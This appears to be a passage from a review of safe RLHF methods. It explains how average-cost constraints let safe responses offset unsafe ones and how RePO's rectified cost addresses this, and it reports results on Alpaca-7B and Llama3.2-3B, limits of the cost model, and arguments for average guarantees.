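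Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". In their example, a model answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the average limit, but the second response is unsafe. They also took a model that already met the average limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe, and found that further training under that limit did not make it safer.

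### Counting only the harm

Their remedy, RePO, replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging. The costs of −10 and 5 then have an average of 2.5 instead of −2.5, so the model fails. As with strong regret, safe cases can no longer offset unsafe ones. A training round has four steps:

1. The language model responds to a batch of prompts, and the two scoring models rate each response.
2. For responses with a cost of zero or less, training increases only helpfulness.
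3. For the others, training combines helpfulness, with weight 1/(1 + λ), and lower cost, with weight λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 4, the weights are 20% and 80%.
4. The algorithm raises λ in proportion to the average of the rectified costs, up to a maximum. It never lowers λ.

Peng and colleagues prove that the rectified problem is equivalent to a limit on every response, but the proof lets λ grow without bound. In practice they cap λ, so a gain in helpfulness may still outweigh some harm. A finite penalty also treats a cost of 1 in 5% of responses the same as a cost of 5 in 1%. The theorem again applies to an exact solution, not the trained model.

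RePO was tested on two small models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, and compared with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other. The cost model and GPT-4 each judged whether responses were safe.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
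| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was well below zero, but the cost model still rated 23% of its responses as unsafe. RePO had the highest share of safe responses for both models and slightly improved their helpfulness scores, whereas Safe RLHF lowered them. But RePO did not keep every response within the limit either, since the cost model still rated 4% to 9% of them as unsafe.

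Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the rectified cost alone. That comparison is less convincing for Alpaca, because they may have used the version that Safe RLHF's developers had trained and released. If so, the two models may also differ in their training data and settings.

RePO depends heavily on the cost model, which both guides training and supplies one of the two safety ratings. GPT-4 rated far fewer of RePO's responses as safe than the cost model did. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, because GPT-4 judged a largely different set. The two ratings also order the methods differently. On Alpaca, the cost model rated Safe RLHF safer than SACPO, but GPT-4 rated it less safe.

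Pandit and colleagues report that the Safe RLHF cost model rated a refusal to help steal government data as unsafe, apparently because the refusal contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical". They attribute other errors to the training data. Five responses to one prompt provide ten pairwise comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. The model may then give a positive cost to a harmless response because it is slightly less safe than another harmless one. Pandit and colleagues' own cost model agreed with human judgments about 92% of the time. Even a limit enforced perfectly on every response would therefore cover only the harm the cost model recognizes.

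### In defense of average guarantees

Many authors explain clearly that their guarantee concerns an average, so a reader who checks the definitions will not be misled. Vignola and colleagues say so where they define their constraint. Yu and colleagues give a formula for their violation measure, and Dai and colleagues print the original limit, which applies to every response, next to the average that replaces it.

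A guarantee for every case may also be impossible. As described earlier, unbounded disturbances can rule out any policy that is safe with probability one. Similarly, a standard language model gives every possible sequence of words a positive probability. If even one of those sequences is harmful, the model cannot satisfy a limit on every response unless a separate filter blocks that sequence. Pandit and colleagues argue that enforcing such a limit would also make training brittle, because the most harmful response found would determine each update.

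Stricter guarantees can also require more information and reduce performance. According to *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, methods that keep every step safe throughout training need either detailed knowledge of the environment or a safe initial policy. They also explore more cautiously than methods that aim for safety only after convergence.

These are good reasons to prove theorems about averages, but they do not justify presenting such a theorem as a solution to catastrophic violations. Bai and colleagues could have written "zero expected violation" in their title without weakening their result. They would then have had to argue separately that limiting the average violation is enough for a power system or a self-driving car.
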